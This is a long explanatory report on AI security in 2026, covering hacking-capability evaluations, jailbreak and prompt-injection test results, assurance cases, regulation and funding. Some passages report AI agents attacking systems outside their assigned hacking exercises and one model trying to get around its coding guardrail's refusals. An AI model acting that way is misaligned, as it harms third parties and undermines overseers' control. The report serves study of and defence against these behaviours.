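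These estimates get less reliable as the tasks get longer. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the task set can't measure that model's limit. For most tasks, AISI also relied on estimates of how long an expert would need instead of timing one. Still, others have found similar rates. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that worked with ten security professionals, found a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

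*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest practice network. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no weak path planted for models to find, and it took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only in July, failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

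AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and a configuration mistake gave them more initial access than intended. The network had automatic security controls but no staff watching for intruders, and it was smaller than most company networks, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. The result therefore doesn't show that either model could break into a well-run company unnoticed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that on a harder set of challenges with real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of those rated hard and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%, but neither solved any in the top category.

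These tests did not measure attacks on AI systems, but they are relevant because much of an AI product is ordinary software. Attackers may soon be able to search that software for flaws for the price of computing time. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them to escape the browser's sandbox and run commands on the computer. Developers rely on similar sandboxes to limit what a tricked agent can do. If AI makes sandboxes cheaper to break, it weakens one of the few controls testers can check thoroughly.

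Defenders can use the same models as attackers to find and repair flaws first. They also have a head start, because OpenAI trains Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests and gives only approved users access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. An attacker has to get past those safeguards or wait for a comparable model with downloadable weights.

The lag between closed models and open-weight models with similar hacking ability has been getting shorter. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI compared open-weight models with older closed ones. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, but on a simulated network it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. It was therefore four to seven months behind. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between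 January and September 2025.

Open models can also be cheaper to run. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. For an attacker who needs thousands of attempts, a low price may matter more than having a model that reflects the last few months of progress.

If the same lag applied to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, an open model would match it between January and April 2027. This is only an extrapolation, and AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in the spring of 2026.

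### Recorded attacks in 2026

AI systems carried out some of the best-documented real attacks of 2026 during tests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) cites the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and cases from tests by AISI, Anthropic and, according to a press report, Meta. The testers had asked the agents only to do a hacking exercise, but the agents targeted systems outside it.

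AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would do the same, in simulations where it could harm nobody. With its hacking classifiers off, Astra made forbidden attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. OpenAI got the opposite result when it planted tempting targets in the software around a very hard exercise. Sol attacked them in more than half of the runs and Astra in none. OpenAI's test covered only two planted targets, so both results may be right. But they show that a developer can't rely on one such test to predict whether an agent will attack outsiders.

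Two attacks on AI products from June 2026, LayerX's attack on AI browsers and Amazon's jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, were demonstrations by researchers and are not evidence that criminals have done the same.

Companies encounter prompt injection in real use, but incident surveys include only cases that somebody noticed and reported, so they can't show whether defences are gaining on attackers. The best evidence on that question still comes from tests, and the results differ by type of system.

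### Safeguards against misuse of chatbots

The strongest sign of progress is in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). AISI measured how long its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests in two leading systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. For the older system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time. For the newer one, an expert needed more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to develop a new and more complex attack, which succeeded 89% of the time.

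The figure compares only two systems, in one of the areas that developers defend most heavily, so it doesn't show how fast safeguards in general are improving. AISI had also found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

Protection varies widely between systems and between types of harm. AISI found that some recent systems could still be broken with basic, publicly available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours. Some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak. The talk *State of Jailbreaks* describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. AISI attributes such gaps mainly to how much work each company has put into its defences. It adds that a subject with few harmless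 uses is easier to block without annoying legitimate users.

Hacking requests are harder to block because security staff ask many of the same questions as criminals. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in 2026, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, some within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent, which cites OpenAI's system card. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks and didn't seem to make the model worse at hacking. OpenAI blocked the attacks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

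In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that difference may come from how OpenAI chose its attacks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that attacking models wrote the fixed jailbreak tests specifically to beat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to score badly. To check that the improvement wasn't limited to familiar attacks, OpenAI took half of those prompts from an attacker it hadn't used in training.

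The card also describes a test that comes closer to measuring how much effort an attacker needs. An attacking model holds a conversation with the target and adjusts its approach after each answer. The target passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of *n* attempts. Astra did better than its predecessors on this test too, against attackers quite different from those in its training. OpenAI ran both tests without the classifiers that protect the finished product, so a real attacker would face more obstacles.

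Jailbreaks that take longer to find may not stay more expensive. If an expert charged $200 an hour, the jailbreak for the older system in AISI's comparison would cost about $33, and the one for the newer system at least $1,400. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost about $11 an hour. If a model could find the newer jailbreak in the same seven hours at that price, the cost would fall to about $80, little more than twice the $33. Breaking into a network and jailbreaking a chatbot are different tasks, so this only illustrates how cheap automated work could cancel most of a 40-fold rise. Automated methods have already defeated some of the best-defended systems, according to AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*.

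For biological misuse, the best-protected chatbots have gained on people who attack them by hand. The gain is probably largest against novices, who AISI expects would need far longer than its experts to get past the safeguards. Novices would also benefit most from a chatbot's help. The evidence of a gain is much weaker for other subjects and less protected chatbots.

### Agents that browse and read email

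Resistance to prompt injection improved a lot between OpenAI's July and September models. Gray Swan tested both with 1,810 attacks selected from its early 2026 contests and estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. Averaged across scenarios, that chance fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

Those two numbers are broadly comparable because they come from the same attacks and the same number of attempts. However, OpenAI specifies that Astra had safeguards switched on and doesn't say whether Sol had them too. The contests took place before OpenAI released either model, so the attacks were not designed to beat Astra. An attacker who adapted to it would probably do better than 8.5%.

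OpenAI's own automated test shows a much larger improvement. Indirect injections succeeded in 3.77% of queries for Sol and 0.21% for Astra, about an 18-fold drop. These rates are per query, so they aren't comparable with Gray Swan's 8.5% unless one is converted. If every scenario had the same chance of success on each try, Gray Swan's results would be equivalent to about 2.1% per attempt for Sol and 0.6% for Astra, only a 3.5-fold drop. The smaller improvement is probably the better guide, because OpenAI trained Astra against automated attackers like those in its own test, whereas Gray Swan's attacks came from an outside contest.

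| Test | Unit | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's contest attacks | Scenarios broken within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| OpenAI's automated attacks | Successful queries | 3.77% | 0.21% |

Neither row can be compared with other companies' results, because those companies run different tests. Comparing OpenAI's own models over several years is also difficult, because the company has dropped two older injection tests that recent models nearly always pass.

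Another test in the card simulated a message board where agents might read other agents' messages. OpenAI gave each model a browsing task on a computer that also held the board, with posts urging the model to reveal private information or approve improper access. Sol followed the posts' instructions in 52% of runs. Astra looked at the board and sometimes engaged with it, but never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so Sol's rate is a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use, but the difference between the models is large.

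Even so, an attacker can make 15 attempts with almost no effort or expense, and someone attacking an email agent can send the same message to many people at once. If each message had a 0.6% chance of working, an attacker who reached 10,000 users could expect about 60 successes. Filters and limits on the agent's actions would reduce that number. Most criminals also couldn't write attacks as good as those in Gray Swan's test on their own, but they could easily copy published ones.

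Developers are therefore making these agents harder to fool, but attacks are not yet too expensive to try. Whether an attack is profitable still depends more on what the agent can do once fooled than on how hard it is to fool.

### Coding agents

Attackers can gain more from a coding agent, because it can run commands and may have access to passwords, keys and a company's source code. Gray Swan's 8.5% figure combines coding with other uses of tools and computers, so it doesn't show how well coding agents alone resist attacks. GPT-Red's attacks on coding agents were among those GPT-5.6 resisted least well, which is a reason for caution.

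The controls around coding agents may be improving faster. In one test, OpenAI started each run just after Auto-Review, the tool that screens its coding agent's actions, had refused an action. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, usually by trying a similar command again, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The test shows that the newer model is less likely to undermine its own guardrail while trying to finish a task. It didn't include an attacker, so it doesn't show how either model would behave after reading a malicious instruction.

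Attackers have gained as well. During AISI's July exercise, an agent ran a campaign against a public project. A human attacker would have needed time and patience to do this, but a model can repeat it against many projects at little cost. A coding agent that installs a package from one of those projects may then run the attacker's code without any prompt injection.

On this evidence, attackers probably have the advantage against coding agents with broad permissions and unrestricted internet access. An owner can remove much of that advantage by running the agent in a sandbox without valuable keys and checking the packages it installs. That protection depends on finding flaws in the sandbox before an attacker does, so owners now have to test the sandbox against AI models that are good at hacking.

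### Open-weight models

Defences against misuse are weakest in open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can easily remove the safeguards. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but it complied after testers repeated the request a few times.

For now, the main limit on misuse is what open models can do. As they improve, attackers will be able to do more with them, while removing the safeguards will still cost almost nothing. The four-to-seven-month lag gives companies time to fix their software, but it doesn't make the open model safer when it arrives.

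Removing dangerous material before training could give more lasting protection, because a model can't easily output what it never learned. In its 2025 report, AISI described early evidence that this can prevent harmful abilities while leaving useful ones intact. In October 2026 it reported a test on open-weight models of proteins. Filtering the training data worked and did little damage to other abilities, but the protection didn't necessarily survive fine-tuning, which is further training of the finished model on new data. The cost of the data and extra training may stop a casual user, but a well-funded group could probably afford it.

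Prompt injection is different because the person running the open model is the victim and wants the defences on. A company can put an open model behind the same filters, sandbox and permission checks as a closed one. But it has to maintain them itself, and an attacker can practise on an identical copy of the model for as long as they like without anyone noticing.

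## How is a claim of security kept valid after release?

A developer who calls a system secure usually relies on several kinds of evidence, such as failed attacks, verified repairs and limits on what the system can do. An assurance case is a structured argument that connects this evidence to the claim that a system is acceptably secure or safe for a stated use. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that aviation and nuclear power already use such cases. A good case also lists the assumptions it depends on, so people can tell when a change has undermined it.

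### The parts of an assurance case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is information such as a test result, and an argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim.

Suppose a company claims that no stranger's email can make its AI assistant send customer data outside the company. It supports this with two smaller claims, that the assistant can send email only to colleagues and that it can't open web addresses. Engineers can check both by reading the code and trying to break the rules. The company then argues that data has no other way out. If the assistant can also write to a calendar that customers can see, this argument fails, even though both smaller claims are still true. The argument also assumes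 that no attacker controls a colleague's account.

The top claim has to be narrow enough to check. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with robots and other AI systems with bodies, recommends that the claim name the model version, tools, tasks, operating conditions and acceptable level of risk. It also warns against pooling evidence without checking whether all of it could fail for the same reason. For example, two filters trained on the same list of attacks may both miss a new one.

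### An example case for safeguards against misuse

The most detailed public example is *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at AISI, the safety organisation Redwood Research and elsewhere. It describes a hypothetical developer whose chatbot has enough knowledge to help a novice (someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) cause large-scale harm. The developer therefore can't argue that the model is harmless and has to show that its safeguards are good enough.

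The top claim is that the chatbot doesn't raise the expected harm above a threshold, T. It rests on three smaller claims:

- The chatbot could add that much risk only by helping novices along one particular path to harm.
- If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures, the risk from that path stays below T.
- The safeguards will stay in place.

The safeguards include trained refusals, classifiers, identity checks, account bans and daily updates against newly found jailbreaks. To measure how much effort they cost an attacker, the developer takes these steps:

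1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
2. Red teamers try to get the requests answered. Each answer gets a score from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the same model gives without safeguards.
3. The developer plots a curve for each red teamer, showing how many requests they got answered in a given time.
4. The developer adds time for account bans. Banning the testers would waste their time, so the developer tells them when they would have lost an account. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new one past the identity checks.
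5. The developer combines the curves into an estimate, E(r), of the time an attacker needs to get r requests past the safeguards.

The next part of the case converts effort into risk. Let p₀(t) be a novice's chance of success after t days with an unprotected chatbot, and let Q be the number of requests a novice makes per day. With safeguards, the novice needs E(r) extra days to make the same progress, so the new chance of success, p₁, satisfies

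p₁(r/Q + E(r)) = p₀(r/Q)

If novices make *a* attempts a year, a success does damage D on average, and f(t) describes how long people persist, the expected damage per year is

R = a·D·∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The risk that the chatbot adds is R with the protected chatbot minus R with no chatbot at all.

Suppose ten novices try each year, each giving up after 60 days, and a success does $1 billion of damage. With no chatbot, each has a 1% chance of success, so the expected damage is $100 million a year. An unprotected chatbot raises that chance to 4% after 40 days of work and 10% after 60. At five requests a day, 40 days of work takes 200 requests. If the red team finds that getting 200 requests past the safeguards adds 20 days, a novice with 60 days makes 40 days' progress and has a 4% chance. The expected damage is then $400 million a year, so the protected chatbot adds $300 million, compared with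 $900 million for the unprotected one. If T is $350 million, the developer can release the protected chatbot.

After release, many more people look for jailbreaks. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps its red team working, lets it search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks, and promises to correct the problem within a month if the forecast risk approaches the threshold T. Clymer and colleagues simulated the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their illustrative numbers, the risk took three months to pass T because novices still needed time to use what they learned, so correcting the problem within a month was soon enough.

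### Where the argument is weakest

The measurement of effort is the best-supported part of the case. The red teamers are more skilled than novices, earn bonuses for successful attacks, and own no shares in the developer. But a record of their attempts provides little evidence about kinds of attack they didn't try.

The conversion from effort to risk is much weaker. Experts have to estimate how many people will try, how long they will persist and how much damage they would do, and nobody can test these estimates by experiment. If the example above had 20 attempts a year instead of ten, the chatbot would add $600 million of risk and exceed the threshold with the same test results. For several important claims, the only evidence in the case is "expert assessment". Clymer and colleagues call the conversion a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is better than no model. Cautious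 estimates help, but a developer who is too cautious will keep raising false alarms.

Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, E(r) falls to almost nothing for everyone who copies it, and the case then depends entirely on the developer responding before anyone can do serious harm. A developer could plausibly do that when the harm requires a weapon that takes months to make, but not when an email agent can leak an inbox within seconds of reading a malicious message. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open question, so a case for an agent would have to rely more on limiting what the agent can do.

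The claim that the safeguards will stay in place rests mostly on the developer's own commitments. The case also assumes that the chatbot can't cause large-scale harm by itself, and that models can't fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. Both assumptions were about the models of early 2025. Since then, OpenAI's agents have spent days intruding into another company's systems during a test. That intrusion doesn't refute either assumption, but a developer who reused the case today would need new evidence for both.

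### Keeping the case current

Older safety cases for aircraft and reactors could stay valid for years because these systems change slowly. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) lists three assumptions behind such cases: the system is fairly stable, the evidence is fairly stable, and people manage the changes. An AI agent can violate all three, for instance when a supplier updates the model without notice.

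The simplest remedy is to give the claim an expiry date. The misuse case forecasts risk one month ahead, so its evidence in effect expires after a month unless the developer tests again. Clymer and colleagues chose a month arbitrarily. They prefer continuous testing because results are hard to extrapolate across a long gap.

Software can also monitor some of the assumptions. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a framework in which labels in the case show which evidence and assumptions each claim depends on, so engineers need to repeat only the checks that a change affects. Monitors update a confidence score for each claim while the system runs, and a claim can be strengthened, weakened or reopened. In the email example, a monitor could reopen the top claim as soon as someone switched off the rule that limits email to colleagues.

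Monitors are much less useful against new attacks, because a newly published jailbreak doesn't show up in the system's logs until somebody uses it, so someone has to follow the research. Events that call for a new test also call for a review of the case, but different events affect different parts of it. A new model version undermines the test results, a new tool connection changes the threat model, and a newly published attack casts doubt on the estimate of the attacker's effort.

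Lee and colleagues propose software that would update the case after each round of design or testing and keep the old versions. A government body or accredited company would check the case, and a registry would let overseers compare versions to see what changed. But automatic updating could add hundreds of passed tests to a case whose central argument no longer holds. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) says that researchers still have to develop principled rules for how new evidence should strengthen or invalidate a claim.

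OpenAI has begun to adopt this approach. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI described how it manages risk from training to release using alignment, sandboxing, monitoring, and safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions.

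OpenAI now requires a model to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. According to 日本時事新聞, each review covers both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. The reviews are needed because each stage relies on different protections. During training, OpenAI depends mainly on isolation and monitoring, and has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. Staff then use the model with access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, so a safety case that relied on isolation is no longer valid. Before a public release, OpenAI also rechecks the alerts from internal use to see whether the model's behaviour has changed.

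A company that writes and judges its own case may overlook weak points in it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would evaluate the company's models for alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's rules for this work cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. It's too early to know whether the assessors will make OpenAI change or withdraw a claim.

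### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act contains the main binding duties, but they differ by type of system. For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, Article 15 requires an appropriate level of security throughout the system's life, including measures against poisoned training data and manipulated inputs. It doesn't say how often to test. Other articles require the provider to monitor the system after sale, report serious incidents, and have it assessed again after a substantial modification. A newly published attack isn't a modification, so it doesn't trigger a new assessment by itself.

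None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The National Law Review gives both new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2025 to the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk. Their developers must carry out and document adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and attack, and report serious incidents without undue delay. Article 55 does not specify how often developers must test, either.

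The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with Article 55. Others have to show this another way. Signatories agree to update their report on a model when something materially undermines the reasons for considering its risks acceptable, and at least every six months for their most capable models. Some models are exempt from the six-monthly update, including those whose capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI's framework matches the company's controls to the code and to a Californian law, and sets out risk tiers, monitoring requirements and incident response procedures.

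ETSI, a European standards organisation, published its AI security standard EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), in December 2025. An earlier specification, which ETSI (2025) announced in April 2025, had 13 principles and 72 more detailed provisions covering five phases of a system's life. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard builds partly on a UK government code of practice. Under that code, developers should treat a major update as a new version of the model and test it again. The standard appears to be voluntary, since the Estonian standards body's catalogue entry for it, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no connected EU directive or regulation.

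In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary too. It recommends that organisations evaluate a system's security and monitor the system in use, at intervals they choose. Federal agencies must follow NIST's general security controls, which NIST has been adapting for AI since August 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is binding. It mainly requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents, and it doesn't prescribe a particular test.

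| Rule | Status | Testing after release | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 and related articles | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Monitoring, and reassessment after a substantial modification | Serious incidents |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Binding since August 2025 | Adversarial testing, no set interval | Serious incidents |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Continuing assessment of risk | Updated model reports, some every six months |
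| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary | New tests after major updates | None to a regulator |
| NIST framework | Voluntary for companies | Intervals chosen by the organisation | None to a regulator |

An ordinary email assistant can fall between these rules. It probably isn't a high-risk system under the AI Act. The model behind it may come under Article 55, but that article is about very large harms. Blockport reports that OpenAI's framework defines systemic risk as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from one incident, which is far more harm than a leaked inbox would cause. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require regular security tests of many software products from December 2027, but it mostly excludes services that run only on a supplier's servers.

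### Documents and security

Critics of compliance argue that it rewards companies for writing documents instead of making their systems secure. A sample safety framework from METR (2025) provides some support for this. METR based the sample mainly on the EU code and published it for developers to adapt, but states that it doesn't believe the sample is state of the art or "reduces risks to acceptable levels". If METR is right, a developer could adopt a document that meets much of the code and still run unacceptable risks.

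Safety cases have failed in this way before. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, which requires a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". Yet in 2006 one of the ministry's Nimrod aircraft, which had a recently completed safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that the Nimrod was already safe. An AI developer about to release a profitable model has a similar reason to assume that the model is safe.

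Researchers who work on AI safety cases disagree about their value. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that several of them gave conflicting answers when asked whether the cases would have a strong, positive influence on safety. In their favour, the post says that safety cases make reasoning explicit and put the burden of proof on the developer.

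Some evidence about security after release would exist even without a legal duty to retest, although defenders of regulation claim otherwise. Researchers at Amazon and LayerX found serious weaknesses in AI products in June 2026, and no law required them to look. Many companies also promise to test. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least 12 companies with published frontier safety frameworks, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that such policies often specify when evaluations should happen, including after deployment. But a company can change its own policy, and outsiders mostly attack famous products. A legal duty may therefore be the only reason anyone retests a little-known assistant that nobody offers a prize for breaking.

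The case for a duty to retest is strong, but the duty's value depends on what counts as a test. A company could meet a six-monthly requirement by replaying a fixed list of old attacks, which would produce almost no new evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe the governance frameworks of 2025 as focusing largely on transparency and risk assessment. A more useful rule would require fresh attacks designed for the current version, a record of the attackers' skill, access and budget, and a review whenever the model, its tools or the known attacks change. It would also let someone outside the company repeat the test and check whether the company's documents are true.

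## Who pays for this work now, and how much?

Governments, charities, AI developers and private investors all pay for AI security, but their figures measure different things, so a total would mean little. A government budget may cover four years of salaries and computing, while an investor's $100 million buys a share in a company that will decide later how to use the money. Some of the money is also more certain to be spent than the rest. Funders usually announce money, then commit it in a budget or contract, then spend it, and most published figures come from the first two stages.

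### Public money in Britain and the EU

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) appears to have the largest public budget for this work. It received £240 million in the government's 2025 Spending Review, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The money is part of £2 billion for AI, which Highways Magazine says covers the four financial years from 2026-27 to 2029-30. If spread evenly, AISI's share would be £60 million a year.

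On 24 October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* announced another £120 million for AISI, or $161 million at the rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the new money covers the same four years, AISI's budget will average £90 million a year, or about $121 million.

The AI Security Institute spends only part of its budget on security testing. It has also published studies of whether chatbots misinform voters, how much AI raises workers' productivity and why models flatter their users. Its total budget is therefore an upper limit on what it spends on security.

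The October package also included £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield" and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in the country's infrastructure. Both will use AI to protect other computer systems. This is different from checking whether the AI itself is secure, although the defending agents will need testing too.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) gives some of its money to outside researchers. In March 2025 the UK government opened a £5 million Challenge Fund for work on misuse of AI and the protection of critical systems. In April 2025 AISI announced 20 awards from an earlier scheme that offered up to £200,000 each, so those awards come to £4 million at most. AISI puts its total grant funding at more than £15 million. That total may include both schemes, so adding them to it could count the same money twice.

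AISI's best-known grant programme, the Alignment Project, had reached £27 million by February 2026 and was funding 60 projects. That money doesn't belong in a total for public security research, because some of it is private and because the programme funds research on how to make AI systems act as people intend, which is a problem even when nobody is attacking them. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists £5.6 million from OpenAI, along with support from Microsoft and others.

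The Laboratory for AI Security Research is much smaller, but its whole purpose is security. According to LASR (2024), the government launched it in November 2024 with £8.2 million from a national security fund, and its partners include the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and Queen's University Belfast. Sims, in *Security Matters*, describes the £8.2 million as an initial round, with industry invited to add more.

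The European Union has paid for similar work through its research programme, Horizon Europe. For example, ELSA, a network of universities and companies working on secure and safe AI, received about €7.5 million for three years from September 2022.

### Public money in the United States

The US counterpart of AISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is the part of NIST that tests advanced models, and it has far less money. For the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in September, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and up to $10 million of that on expanding its work through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. Congress set no minimum for CAISI itself. *NIST Budget Update*, a June presentation by Gates and Szakal (2026), lists CAISI's budget as $11.0 million. AISI's £60 million a year is about seven times as much, even without the October increase.

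The White House has asked Congress for more in fiscal 2027. Gates and Szakal give the requested total as $28.0 million, while the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) gives $27 million. The difference seems to come from a $0.947 million adjustment to the previous year's budget, which only the higher figure includes. About $11 million of the increase would pay for evaluating American and foreign AI systems, including their vulnerabilities. Another $5 million would go to publishing evaluations and promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values", so some of the increase has little to do with security. The request includes 34 new staff for NIST's AI work.

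It would also take money from other research at NIST. Funding for quantum science would fall by $28 million and for biotechnology by $19 million.

A separate bill would give CAISI a permanent legal basis and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would have to pass a second law to provide the money. The White House requested more than that for 2027. The bill's sponsor, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it before a vote. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he conceded nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needs. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Obernolte at a House hearing in 2026 that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026).

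As of early December, Congress hasn't settled any of this. The 2027 fiscal year began on 1 October under a temporary funding law, which expires on 11 December according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Such laws generally keep agencies at the previous year's funding level, so CAISI probably hasn't received its increase.

University researchers depend more on the National Science Foundation (NSF). NSF (2024) expects to award $60 million in the current round of its main security programme, Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace. A research project can receive up to $1.2 million over up to four years, so the round could fund 50 projects of the largest size. But the programme covers all of computer security, so projects on prompt injection compete with projects on encryption and online fraud. It no longer accepts proposals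 for security education, though NSF directs applicants to other programmes, including one that combines training in AI and cybersecurity.

NSF's overall budget is in greater doubt than CAISI's. The White House proposed cutting it from $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion for 2027. The House bill would provide $7 billion, according to *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026), from AERA, an association of education researchers. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists the full $8.8 billion. Even the House's reduction of more than $1.5 billion would be over 90 times the increase proposed for CAISI. Little of that money pays for AI security, but a general cut could still eliminate more university research in the field than CAISI's increase would add.

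The US military also pays for research on attacks against AI, mainly through its research agency, DARPA. In 2019 DARPA announced GARD, a programme on defending machine-learning systems against deceptive inputs. DARPA handed the results to the Pentagon's AI office in 2024, so GARD is no longer a source of funding.

A newer programme, SABER, is closer to security assurance. It will develop ways to find out how vulnerable military AI systems already in use are to deliberate attack. DARPA's *SABER* explains that much of the earlier research focused on AI that performs worse when conditions change, as when a vehicle enters unfamiliar terrain. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems, but the whole programme may cost much more.

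### Philanthropic money

Charitable funders usually include security in wider calls for research on AI safety. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for about $40 million of technical research. The call's 21 topics included jailbreaks, backdoors and alternatives to adversarial training, but also ways of interpreting a model's internal workings. Security's share of the money could have been large or small, depending on who applied.

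Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. It started with more than $10 million from the companies and several philanthropists, and its first aim was to support new evaluations and red-teaming methods. Because developers supplied part of the money, counting all of it as philanthropy would overstate how much independent support the field receives.

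### What developers disclose

Developers may well spend more on securing their models than every funder described so far, but they publish too little for anyone to check. OpenAI has described the computing power behind GPT-Red, its automated attacker, only by comparing it with the training of a production model. That suggests a very large bill, but no one can put a figure on it without knowing what the production model cost to train. Microsoft has said how many products its red team tested, and Google has described which teams do the work, but neither account includes a budget.

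Payments to outsiders, such as Google's rewards for reports of AI flaws and Anthropic's jailbreak prizes, are among the few sums in the field that funders describe as already spent. They are very small and exclude the salaries of the people who read the reports and fix the flaws.

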